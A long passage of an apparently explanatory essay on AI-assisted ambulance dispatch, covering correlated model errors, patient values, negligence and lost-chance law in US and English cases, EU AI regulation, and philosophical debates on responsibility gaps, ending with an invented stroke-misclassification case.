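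The value of a second model depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 30 of 100 choices between two patients. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 42 choices, including 21 of the first model's 30 mistakes. A nurse who reviewed those 42 choices could correct many of the mistakes. But both models would probably work from the same dispatcher's notes. If they were wrong together in 24 choices, they would disagree in only 12, and the nurse would see just 6 of the first model's mistakes. For a caller whose symptoms never reached the notes, two models may be no better than one, and a second conversation with the caller would help more.

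### Whose values should the system use?

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, raised a different worry about autonomy, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. A patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, while the system's ranking of treatments reflects someone else's view of what matters. McDougall argued that if such value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine may return to paternalism, with the computer deciding for patients as doctors once did. She wanted systems to be "value-flexible", meaning that they respond to each patient's goals. She later denied, in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), that her view was apocalyptic, and said that these systems also create opportunities for shared decision-making.

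The weight given to pain in an ambulance queue has to be the same for every caller, so the service has to set it. A cancer patient who ranks comfort above survival changes only her own treatment, but callers share a queue. If they could decide how heavily the service weighs their pain, a man who called his pain intolerable would move ahead of a woman who called hers bad, and everyone would soon have a reason to use the strongest word available.

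A caller can claim more when the question is what kind of help to send, or whether to send any. A patient can decline hospital and ask for pain relief at home. She can accept a longer wait for a crew that is able to give it, or give up her place in the queue because her daughter will drive her. These choices rarely take anything from other callers, and some of them free an ambulance. Even the ranking could change slightly for a terminally ill patient who has refused resuscitation. If the rule gives her points for a risk of death that she does not want anyone to prevent, a dispatcher could ask what help she does want and rank her by how badly she needs it, giving her breathlessness the same weight as anyone else's.

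## Who is legally liable for a delayed response?

A caller who has no veto over her place in the queue can still sue if help comes too late. She would usually sue for negligence, and would have to prove that the service owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable service, that the breach caused her harm, and that courts award damages for harm of that kind. If the father in Brighton dies after a crew goes to the wrong street, his daughter may find the carelessness easy to prove, but she must also show that he would probably have lived if the crew had come straight to him.

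The defendant is usually an organisation, because employers have to pay for their staff's negligence at work. A dispatcher rarely pays damages herself, whether she followed the software or overrode it, so liability is a poor guide to who was morally at fault.

### When does a service owe a duty to one caller?

A doctor plainly owes her patient a duty of care, so in most medical cases nobody disputes it. Emergency services may not owe that duty to the individual who needs help. The common law doesn't oblige anyone to rescue a stranger, and American courts have often treated a city's emergency response as an obligation to the public as a whole. Under this public duty doctrine, "a duty to all is a duty to no one", and an individual cannot sue unless an exception applies. Washington State has four exceptions, which cover laws meant to protect a particular group, officials who fail to enforce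 a law, rescues that an authority has begun, and special relationships, which usually depend on an express assurance of help.

The leading Washington case began on 7 February 2017, when Delaura Norg woke to find her husband Fred unresponsive. She rang 911 at 4.42 am and gave the right address. Within a minute the dispatcher had assigned three Seattle fire department units, the nearest three blocks away. The crews assumed the call came from a nursing home that often needed them, drove past the Norgs' building and reported at 4.49 that they had arrived. They reached Fred Norg about 16 minutes after the call began. He survived a heart attack, but the couple said a lack of oxygen had damaged his brain.

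Seattle argued that the public duty doctrine barred the Norgs' claim. In *Norg v. City of Seattle*, Justice Yu (2023) held that the doctrine covers only obligations that a statute or ordinance places on government. The Norgs relied instead on the common law rule that anyone who begins to help a person in need must take reasonable care. A private ambulance company would have to follow that rule, and Washington's legislature has made cities liable to the same extent as private parties. The city therefore owed the Norgs a duty once it undertook to respond. This reasoning does not depend on a human taking the call, so the duty would probably be the same if a voice agent had taken the address and promised help.

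The court divided five to four, according to MRSC's *A Duty to All is a Duty to No One* (2023), a guide for the state's local governments. The dissenters relied on *Cummins v. Lewis County* (2006), in which the same court had rejected a claim over a man who gave his address, reported a medical emergency and hung up. The operator suspected a prank and sent a police officer, and the man died of a heart attack. Yu distinguished the case because Delaura Norg had stayed on the line for over 15 minutes and heard that help was coming. Justice Madsen wrote in dissent that a tax-funded service must respond to everybody, so it owes its duty to everybody, and that the majority had created almost unlimited liability. She was right that the service is for everyone, but that doesn't explain why a crew on its way to a particular flat should owe the people inside less care than a private crew would.

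When the case returned to the trial court, Seattle argued that a voluntary rescuer is liable only in narrower circumstances, such as when others have relied on the promise of help, but the trial judge rejected this. The jury found that the city's negligence had caused injury and awarded $3,275,000. Judge Feldman upheld the result in November 2024, in the second appeal in *Norg v. City of Seattle*. The city had warned that such a duty would alarm fire departments and private ambulance companies across the state. Feldman answered that liability is already limited because a defendant pays only for the harm its carelessness caused. The Association of Washington Cities' *WA Supreme Court limits "public duty doctrine," impacting city employee liability* (2023) advised cities to review their emergency procedures.

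Other states are stricter. New York requires direct contact between the city and the injured person or, in some cases, a close relative. In *Laratro v. City of New York* (2006), its highest court rejected a stroke patient's claim because a colleague had made the 911 call for him. This rule suits emergency medicine poorly because the sickest patients are the least able to call.

The English Court of Appeal reached a result similar to *Norg* in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), holding that the London Ambulance Service owed a patient a duty of care once it had accepted the call. A doctor visiting a woman with severe asthma rang for an ambulance at 4.25 pm. It arrived 40 minutes later, despite assurances during further calls that it was on its way, and the woman stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The trial judge found that the crew should have arrived at least 14 minutes sooner and that a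 crew member had falsified the recorded arrival time. The doctor said that if she had known about the delay, she would have had the husband drive the patient to hospital.

The assurances mattered because they discouraged the family from finding another way to get there. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered the opposite mistake, an overstated wait. A hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have examined him within 30 minutes. He went home after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage. The court held that the hospital owed him a duty not to give misleading information about the wait. An ambulance service that gives callers an automated estimate probably owes them a similar duty to produce it with reasonable care.

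### Immunity for emergency workers

Even where there is a duty, a statute may protect the people who carry it out. Washington's statute, published by Counsel Stack as *Physician's trained advanced emergency medical technician and paramedic* (2026), covers good-faith acts and omissions by paramedics, emergency medical technicians and first responders while they give emergency medical care, but not gross negligence. The usual justification is that people who must act quickly with little information should not have to fear a lawsuit over every error.

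New Jersey has a comparable statute. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Immunity for Paramedics in Infant's Brain Injury* (2026) describes how paramedics following a doctor's telephone orders twice failed to insert a breathing tube into a baby before succeeding on the third attempt. The child suffered a brain injury. The state's Supreme Court unanimously held that the paramedics were immune.

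Immunity is less certain for work surrounding treatment, such as driving. On 29 October 2026, a divided Washington Supreme Court held that the state's immunity does not cover driving an ambulance (Adlin, 2026, *EMT Immunity Doesn't Cover Driving, Wash. Justices Say*). The claimant had argued that the statute defines emergency medical services separately from transport, according to an opinion published by Washington Courts. The same argument might apply to a dispatcher choosing a vehicle. Deciding whether a patient needs a nurse or an ambulance looks much more like medicine, but the statute's list of protected workers does not mention dispatchers or software companies.

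### Mistakes and priority rules

In both *Norg* and *Kent*, the service made a mistake while responding to one patient. A patient who waits because a priority rule put someone else first has a much weaker claim. The Court of Appeal stressed in *Kent* that an ambulance had been available and that no other patient had a competing need for it. It did not decide whether a service would be liable if it had reasonably sent the ambulance elsewhere. English courts are also reluctant to decide how a public body should divide limited resources.

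Washington also protects some policy choices, but in *King v. City of Seattle* (1974) the state's Supreme Court required a city that claims this protection to show that it had consciously weighed the risks and advantages. A city might meet this test if its council had debated how much worse it is to divert a patient who needs an ambulance than to send an ambulance unnecessarily. It probably would not if an engineer had set the alert threshold at 80 per cent to keep the number of alerts manageable. The test gives cities a legal reason to discuss such values openly.

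It is harder to say when relying on software breaches the duty of care. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way and whether their view withstands logical analysis. A dispatcher who follows an approved risk score could usually meet that standard, and so could one who overrides it because she heard something alarming. The claimant may do better to argue that the service bought an inadequately tested system or ignored signs that it was failing. The claimant would need records of earlier patients' outcomes, which a service that never followed up its patients will not have. Its mistakes would then be harder to prove, but a court might treat the lack of follow-up as careless in itself.

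### The case of Pamela Hogan

Seattle's best-known recent lawsuit over an ambulance delay raised all of these problems, and no jury heard it. Beekman describes the case in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*. On 8 April 2022, Pamela Hogan, aged 71, called 911 with severe knee pain. A fire department dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line that American Medical Response (AMR) runs for the city. She told the nurse that she was trapped in bed, that her pain was ten out of ten, and that she couldn't walk, eat, drink or get to the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours.

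Hogan rang 911 four more times that evening. She did not reach a nurse again, and several dispatchers said she would have to wait. One of them, on hearing that she had congestive heart failure, answered, "We are not going to play that game." Hogan also said the department could break down the door of her seventh-floor apartment if necessary. The ambulance came in the middle of the night, more than ten hours after her first call. By then she was no longer answering her phone. The crew left after three minutes, apparently without seeing her. Six weeks later, someone found her body on the floor beside her bed.

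The city's contract allowed this wait because the one-hour limit on 911 ambulances no longer covered ambulances that a nurse ordered. That exemption determines whether AMR owes the city a penalty, but not what AMR or the city owed Hogan, who had not agreed to it. The nurse's recommendation of four hours would have been a better guide to what reasonable care required.

Her estate sued Seattle and AMR in 2025, and the defendants disputed that the delay had killed her. There was no autopsy, and the medical examiner gave heart disease as the probable cause of death. Her phone records showed a few calls to customer-service and clinic numbers about two days after the missed ambulance, so she may have survived for some time. The estate pointed out that the receipts and food in her apartment all dated from before her 911 calls. Its medical experts said lying immobile had probably worsened her heart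 problems and contributed to her death. The defendants' experts said the department and the nurse line had responded appropriately to knee pain.

Judge David Keenan of the King County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case because these facts were still in dispute. He later ruled that the city had owed Hogan a duty of care, and he declined to rule out its responsibility for what AMR did. The question of responsibility for AMR matters to any city that contracts out its nurse line. An organisation is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but courts make exceptions, including for some duties that the organisation cannot legally delegate. If Hogan's case fell within an exception, Seattle could not have escaped liability by arguing that transferred callers had left its system. Keenan's rulings do not bind other courts, and he did not find that either defendant had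 been negligent.

Before the trial, which was due in September 2026, the estate agreed to dismiss Seattle from the case. A few hours later, it settled with AMR on confidential terms. AMR also paid for the city's defence. Washington's Public Records Act requires cities to disclose their settlements, but Seattle was no longer a party to the case. Peter Mullenix, a malpractice lawyer who advises a patient-safety group, told Beekman that the sequence may have been "legal gamesmanship" to keep the terms secret. The settlement spared the family a trial, but the public did not learn the amount or whether a jury would have blamed the nurse line, the dispatchers or the ambulance crew.

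AI prompts played no part in Hogan's transfer, because Seattle's live prompts began in December 2023, about 20 months after her calls. Some incident records still link the prompts to her case. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* dates the live analysis to December 2023 but attributes delays and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit" partly to it. The entry does not name Hogan but probably refers to her lawsuit. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that such entries are not its official view.

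### Would the patient have lived?

Hogan's estate would have had to prove causation, which is the hardest part of many claims about delay. Courts normally require the claimant's account to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. Suppose a patient has a 40 per cent chance of survival if an ambulance comes promptly and a 25 per cent chance if it comes late. Out of 100 such patients, 75 would die after a late response and 60 after a prompt one. The delay therefore accounts for 15 of the 75 deaths, so the probability that a patient who died would otherwise have lived is 20 per cent. Because this is below 50 per cent, all 75 families would lose their claims.

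Let *s* be the chance of survival with a prompt response and *d* the chance with the delay. If delay never saves anyone, the probability that a patient who died after the delay would have lived with a prompt response is (*s* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). This probability exceeds one half only if the delay more than doubles the risk of death.

| Survival if prompt | Survival if delayed | Probability that delay caused a given death | More likely than not? |
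|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 20% | No |
| 70% | 25% | 60% | Yes |
| 94% | 90% | 40% | No |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | No |

The third row is patient A from the earlier comparison of two people waiting for one ambulance. Speed helped him four times as much as it helped B, but if he died after waiting, his family would still fail this test. The last row resembles a cardiac arrest outside hospital, which roughly one patient in ten survives. If a patient's chance of survival was 50 per cent or less even with prompt help, the family can never pass on these figures alone. The test therefore gives services the weakest financial reason to avoid delay in some of the cases where minutes matter most. Evidence about the individual can change the result, such as a report that a bystander saw the collapse and started CPR at once.

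Courts have disagreed about whether to compensate the lost chance itself. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's failure to investigate a lump had reduced a man's chance of surviving cancer from 42 to 25 per cent, and the House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39 to 25 per cent, and Washington's Supreme Court allowed the claim. That court confirmed in *Mohr v. Grantham* (2011) that the lost chance is an injury in its own right and that damages should be proportional to it. Many but not all other American states take a similar approach.

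American courts often calculate the proportion by subtraction. If full damages for a death were $1 million, a drop in survival from 40 to 25 per cent would give the family $150,000. But only bereaved families can sue for a death, so if all 75 recovered that sum, the service would pay $11.25 million for delays that caused 15 deaths. Using the 20 per cent figure instead would give each family $200,000 and bring the total to $15 million. The all-or-nothing rule makes larger errors, awarding too little in some cases and too much in others. It awards nothing in the first row of the table. In the second row it gives full damages to all 75 families, although the delay caused only 45 of the deaths.

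The English majority feared that compensating lost chances would greatly expand liability, and damages paid by a public ambulance service may come out of money for ambulances. That is a reason to limit the damages, but a poor reason to pay nothing for a kind of carelessness that predictably kills 15 people in every hundred.

A Seattle case now on appeal concerns the death of Antonio Mays Jr., a teenager who was shot on 29 June 2020 at the Capitol Hill Organized Protest, a protest zone that covered eight blocks of the city. Paramedics had driven away from a vehicle whose occupants were trying to flag them down. The Spokesman-Review reports that after a month-long trial and 12 days of deliberation, a jury found separately that the city had been negligent and that its negligence had caused the death. The jury awarded more than $30.5 million, most of it to Mays's father.

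Seattle argues that Mays had only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of survival regardless of emergency care, and it is challenging the jury instructions, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle appeals $30.5M verdict over EMS response in CHOP shooting death* (2026). If care would not have changed his chance, the paramedics' departure made no difference. If the city means that even the best care would have given him at most a 10 per cent chance, he lost no more than that chance, and proportional damages would be about $3 million. But the jury heard the medical evidence and evidently did not accept that his case was hopeless.

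### What the EU requires of dispatch software

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 tries to prevent harm by regulating AI systems beforehand, whereas negligence law applies after harm occurs. The uses the Act classes as high-risk include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or prioritizing their dispatch, and triaging emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest model and the Swedish risk score both appear to fit. The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not those that profile people, which includes predicting a patient's health from her data.

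Older software may fall outside the Act altogether. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A scripted interview, or a calculation that finds the nearest free ambulance, may therefore not be covered, even if the software sends the ambulance without human approval. A learned model will usually count as high-risk, even if it only advises a dispatcher. The Act's treatment of a system therefore depends partly on how the system works, although a patient might care more about how much it decides.

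The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, so a service could not comply just by adding an override button. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them.

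Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They have to identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. This rule would have required the kind of review that Seattle skipped. A person significantly affected by a decision can also demand a clear explanation of the AI's role in it, and of the decision's main elements, if she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or rights. The right to an explanation doesn't entitle her to a faster response or compensation, but a family that suspects a negligent delay could use the explanation to decide whether to sue.

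These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law which entered into force on 27 July moved the start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many existing systems comply. A European service could therefore use a model for years before it had to meet these duties.

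### Suing the software's manufacturer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. An emergency service that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

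Software is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Nobody can expect a model to recognise every cardiac arrest, so a missed emergency does not by itself prove a defect. The Danish model missed some, though fewer than the dispatchers did. A claimant would have a better case if the software had a much higher error rate for callers with strong accents and the developer had neither tested for this nor warned anyone about it.

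Courts will be able to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume a defect. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but only if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The presumption would help a family that cannot reconstruct how a neural network ranked the call. It would probably not help if everyone agreed on how the network had failed but a faster response would have had only a 20 per cent chance of saving the patient. Compensation for a lost chance will still depend on national law. French courts, for example, have long awarded it.

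The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability merely because someone else's conduct also contributed to the damage, which weakens any argument by the manufacturer that the dispatcher made the final decision. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help people prove negligence involving AI but withdrew them in 2025, so national law still governs claims against the ambulance service. In Britain, strict liability still depends on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is unsettled whether software supplied on its own is a product under that Act.

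### When no person really decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. If the decision uses health data, it needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Asking a frightened caller for explicit consent is hardly practical, so a service that wanted software alone to decide who waits would normally need specific legislation. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025.

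A service may not avoid the restriction simply by putting a dispatcher at the end of the process. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The Swedish dispatchers in the MADLAD trial discussed the patients with nurses and departed from the score in about a fifth of situations, so their choices were probably not solely automated. A service whose dispatchers accepted 99 in 100 recommendations within seconds would have a weaker case that its decisions were not solely automated.

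The UK relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on health data still face tighter limits, much like those in the EU. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

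Dispatchers review the allocations made by SECAmb's Auto Dispatch after it makes them. If they have the time and information to change a bad allocation, a person is "meaningfully" involved. If not, the next question is whether the allocation had a significant effect on the patient. Choosing between two ambulances that are both three minutes away probably has none, but leaving one patient without a vehicle so that another can have it surely does. A right to contest that decision has little value if the service considers the complaint the next day, so callers need a quick way to have a person review their case.

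### American rules on AI

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's category for emergency calls, so the laws that apply to a 911 centre are mainly general state laws. One of the most relevant is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, even if that would be obvious to a reasonable person. A Texas city using a voice agent like the one in New Orleans would probably have to tell callers explicitly that the voice was automated.

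The Texas law also requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment. In an emergency, they may do so as soon as reasonably possible, which would permit a text message after the call. It is less clear whether a city's 911 centre counts as a healthcare provider when its software only prompts a dispatcher. If it doesn't, a Texas city could use prompts like Seattle's without telling the caller, who never interacts with the software directly.

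## How should responsibility for a delay be shared?

Most delays never go to court, and a settlement like the one in Pamela Hogan's case can end a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong. Patients and families still want to know who was responsible, and that depends first on why the ambulance was late.

### Four causes of a delay

A delay may occur because there are too few vehicles. If the dispatcher has classified every caller correctly and each crew is with somebody at least as ill as the patient who is waiting, she can help that patient sooner only by making another wait. The people who set the service's budget and decide how many crews work each shift should explain this delay.

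A delay may also occur because a defensible rule gave the patient lower priority. For example, a man with a broken hip may wait two hours while callers with chest pain go ahead of him, without anyone having made a mistake. He can ask whoever adopted the rule to justify it. If they have good reasons, nobody deserves blame for the two hours he spent in pain. Shortages and rules usually cause delays together, since a shortage means that some patients must wait and the rule determines which.

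A wrong classification puts the patient in a different place in the queue from the one the service's own rule would have assigned. The call-taker may have misheard, the script may have contained the wrong questions, or a model may have misclassified the answers. The people to question are then the call-taker and those who wrote, trained, tested or approved the tool.

Finally, the service may fail to reassess a patient or follow up with her. A priority that was correct at noon can be wrong by one o'clock if she becomes drowsy. Managers decide how often staff check on waiting patients, so they share responsibility for a missed check with the person who missed it. Seattle's failure to track the ambulances that nurses order is another example of poor follow-up.

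An investigator can separate these causes by changing one fact at a time and working out when the ambulance would have arrived. The investigator needs to be independent because each party prefers a different explanation. The ambulance service would rather blame demand, the government that funds it would rather blame staff errors, and the vendor would rather blame something other than its software.

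### Blame, answerability and repair

Blaming someone means judging that she did wrong and had no good excuse. Holding her answerable means only requiring her to explain and justify what she did. A duty to repair requires putting things right as far as possible, for example with an apology, money or a change that protects future patients. If an ambulance has a burst tyre on the way to a call, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the service still owes the patient another ambulance and an explanation.

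Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide responsibility more finely, into four kinds. The first is culpability, which is close to blame. The second is the ordinary duty to give other people reasons for what we do, and the third is a public official's duty to answer to a body that can question and judge her. The fourth is active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. AI can weaken all four, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, a service that quickly compensates a family but leaves its software unchanged has repaired part of the harm without doing anything to prevent it from happening again.

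Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think something would be lost if we gave up on blame and concentrated on explanation and repair. In their view, the prospect of blame gives people a reason to be careful, and blame lets those who were wronged express justified resentment. But blame has to be fair, and some philosophers argue that with AI it often cannot be.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is said to exist when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for what she does with a machine if it works as its manual says, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator has control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because nobody can say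 in advance exactly how they will behave.

One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very rare by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer may suffer badly, but Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame anyone, since the designers did their best and the system is meant for places where no expert can check it.

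Applied to dispatch, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The dispatcher did not control what the model recommended.
3. The developer could not foresee the recommendation, because the model learned its rule from data.
4. The model cannot deserve blame.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm.

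Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued in the same way about autonomous weapons that commit what would normally be a war crime. He considered holding the designers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and rejected each option. Sparrow says we could insist on holding the officer responsible, but only by sometimes blaming him for actions he did not control (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thought society would not give up learning machines, so it would have to change its moral practices and laws.

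### Was the error really unforeseeable?

The first premise is widely accepted. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes the fourth, but a patient would gain little if that premise were false, because a blameworthy model would still have no money to compensate her and no authority to hire another crew.

The second premise is true but incomplete, because a dispatcher who does not control the recommendation may still control whether it takes effect. How much this matters depends on whether she had the time and information she needed to override it.

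The third premise is the weakest. A developer can often predict the kind of mistake a neural network will make, even though nobody can predict its output for a particular call. Matthias considers a version of this reply in a footnote about lifts that learn from a building's traffic. He says that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. This seems wrong, because blame for carelessness usually requires foresight of a type of harm, which error rates provide. For example, a council that knows three people a year are hurt at a junction cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know who they would be.

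The evidence may also be easy to collect. Suppose a model misreads one in five stroke patients whose speech is slurred. If the developer tests it on 20 recordings of such patients, it has about a 1 per cent chance of getting them all right. The test would almost certainly reveal the problem, so a developer who didn't run it would have trouble calling the problem unforeseeable. The reply is weaker for systems that keep learning after release, which Matthias particularly had in mind, because their behaviour can change after the test.

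The conclusion also follows only if the list of candidates is complete, and the list omits the people who decided to use the model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system, with enough training to understand the danger, can be blamed for the resulting deaths. A medical director who switches on an untested model is in a similar position. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without adequate warnings. He treats this as a separate point, though it may be the main one for a patient harmed by the lift.

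These replies still leave some gaps. A service could test its model thoroughly, publish the error rates, give dispatchers time to check, and still misjudge a caller with a very rare condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some gaps are unavoidable and discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare such cases to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Under this proposal, nobody is to blame if the risk was as low as technically feasible and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide how much risk the public should accept. The standard is also incomplete for dispatch, where lowering the risk of under-triage usually raises the risk of over-triage, so no single setting minimises both.

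### Answers without blame

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to the summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that if we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target either, he considers the demand to hold someone responsible misplaced, so there is still no gap.

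This is a fair answer to someone who insists on blame, but not to a daughter who wants to know why her father waited. Another passage by Tigard, quoted in *Find the Gap*, offers her more. He says we often hold people to account because we want them to learn and do better, even if they don't deserve to suffer. The people behind a system can learn and do better whether or not any of them is to blame.

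Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, states this idea as a definite rule. A person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she met the obligation in full. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think the driver callous if he said that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented the death.

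In Kiener's view, AI therefore produces an abundance of responsible people. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to an accident, and each must answer for it. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he argues that one person's responsibility does not shrink when more people are responsible. What a person contributed can affect how strong her duty to answer is and whom we should ask first, but anyone who contributed has to answer. Someone whose action would have caused the harm if something else had not caused it first does not have to answer for it.

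Treating responsibility as abundant fits ambulance delays better than searching for one culprit, but Kiener acknowledges that the difficulty is how to deal with the abundance in practice. For a family, having many responsible organisations can be almost as bad as having none. If six organisations each owe an explanation, each can explain its own part and refer the family to the next, so the family needs one organisation that is obliged to answer first.

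*Tragic Choices* instead argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When a dispatcher has one ambulance for two dying patients, either choice leaves someone without help, and handing the choice to a machine may spare her guilt. That is a humane reason for automation, provided that the service still defends the rule the machine applied, because its managers should have to answer for that rule.

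### The danger of blaming the last person

The opposite danger is that somebody gets the blame too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is the Air France aircraft that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions they had little practice in handling because of automation.

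Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A doctor who has the final say over advice she cannot properly check may become legally responsible for mistakes that began in the software. The argument applies only partly to dispatchers, because their employers usually pay any damages. But a dispatcher can lose her job or her nursing registration, and may believe for years that she killed someone.

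The two dangers can make each other worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's concern that people who cannot find a fair target for their anger will look for a scapegoat. A dispatcher is much easier to identify than the engineer who chose the training data, because her voice is on the recording and her clicks are logged under her name.

The difficulty is older than AI. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any result. He thought we should ask what each official did and whether she could have acted differently. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can punish people for things they could not have known, and blaming everybody collectively, which lets individuals off too lightly.

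Small changes by several people can add up to a large one. Suppose a dangerous mistake has to get past three independent safeguards, and each misses one mistake in five. Of 1,000 mistakes, 8 will reach a patient. If three managers each save a little money on one safeguard, and each safeguard then misses two in five, 64 will reach a patient. Each manager has only doubled the failure rate of one safeguard, but eight times as many mistakes get through. No manager will see this unless somebody is responsible for looking at all three safeguards.

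### A stroke that sounded like drunkenness

In an invented case, a woman of 58 calls from a bus stop at 11 pm on a Saturday. Her speech is slurred, and she says she fell and feels strange. A model analyses her words and voice, labels the call as probable drunkenness and recommends a low priority. The dispatcher accepts the recommendation four seconds later. The service's policy is to ring such patients back after 20 minutes, but nobody rings her. A crew arrives after 50 minutes and finds one side of her face drooping from a stroke.

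The investigator works out when the ambulance would have arrived under different conditions.

| What happens | Time to arrival |
|---|---|
| Wrong priority and no call back | 50 minutes |
| Wrong priority, corrected when staff ring back after 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Right priority from the start | 28 minutes |
| Right priority, and enough crews to meet the standard | 18 minutes |

The 28 minutes is about SECAmb's recent average for emergencies of this kind, and 18 minutes is the English standard. The wrong classification added 22 minutes. The missed call accounts for 15 of those same minutes, since either a correct priority or a timely callback would have prevented them. Adding the two figures gives 37 minutes, more delay than there was to share, so the case supports Kiener's objection to treating responsibility as a pie to be divided. The shortage of crews added at least another 10 minutes.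 It may have added more, because with plenty of ambulances even a low-priority patient might have had one within half an hour.

The dispatcher could hear the slurred speech, and her training would have taught her that it is a sign of stroke. She could have asked the woman to raise both arms. She probably did not know how often the model mistakes illness for drunkenness. Taking only four seconds looks careless if the room was quiet, but less so if nine calls were waiting and her manager had warned her about slow handling. Lim and colleagues point out that both ethics and law treat intense pressure and uncertainty as reasons to hold a person less accountable. That applies to the dispatcher, but not to whoever created the pressure. She owes an honest account of what she heard and why she clicked, but she can do little to repair the harm beyond apologising.

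The medical director had months to think about the same problem. She knew that drunkenness and stroke can sound alike, and she could have insisted on testing the model on recordings of stroke patients before approving it. She also controlled the protocol and could have added a line requiring stroke questions for every caller with newly slurred speech, whatever the model recommended. If she neither asked for the test nor added the line, she deserves more blame than the dispatcher. She can add the line the next morning and have staff search old recordings for similar cases.

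The service as a whole may have had information that no one person in it had. For example, a paramedic might have reported a similar mistake to one office in March, and a hospital might have complained of another to a different office in June. The service also decided how many staff would ring patients back and whether the screen would make "accept" the easy option. Because it can suspend the model, trace other patients and pay compensation, it has the strongest duty to repair the harm, even if no single manager was at fault.

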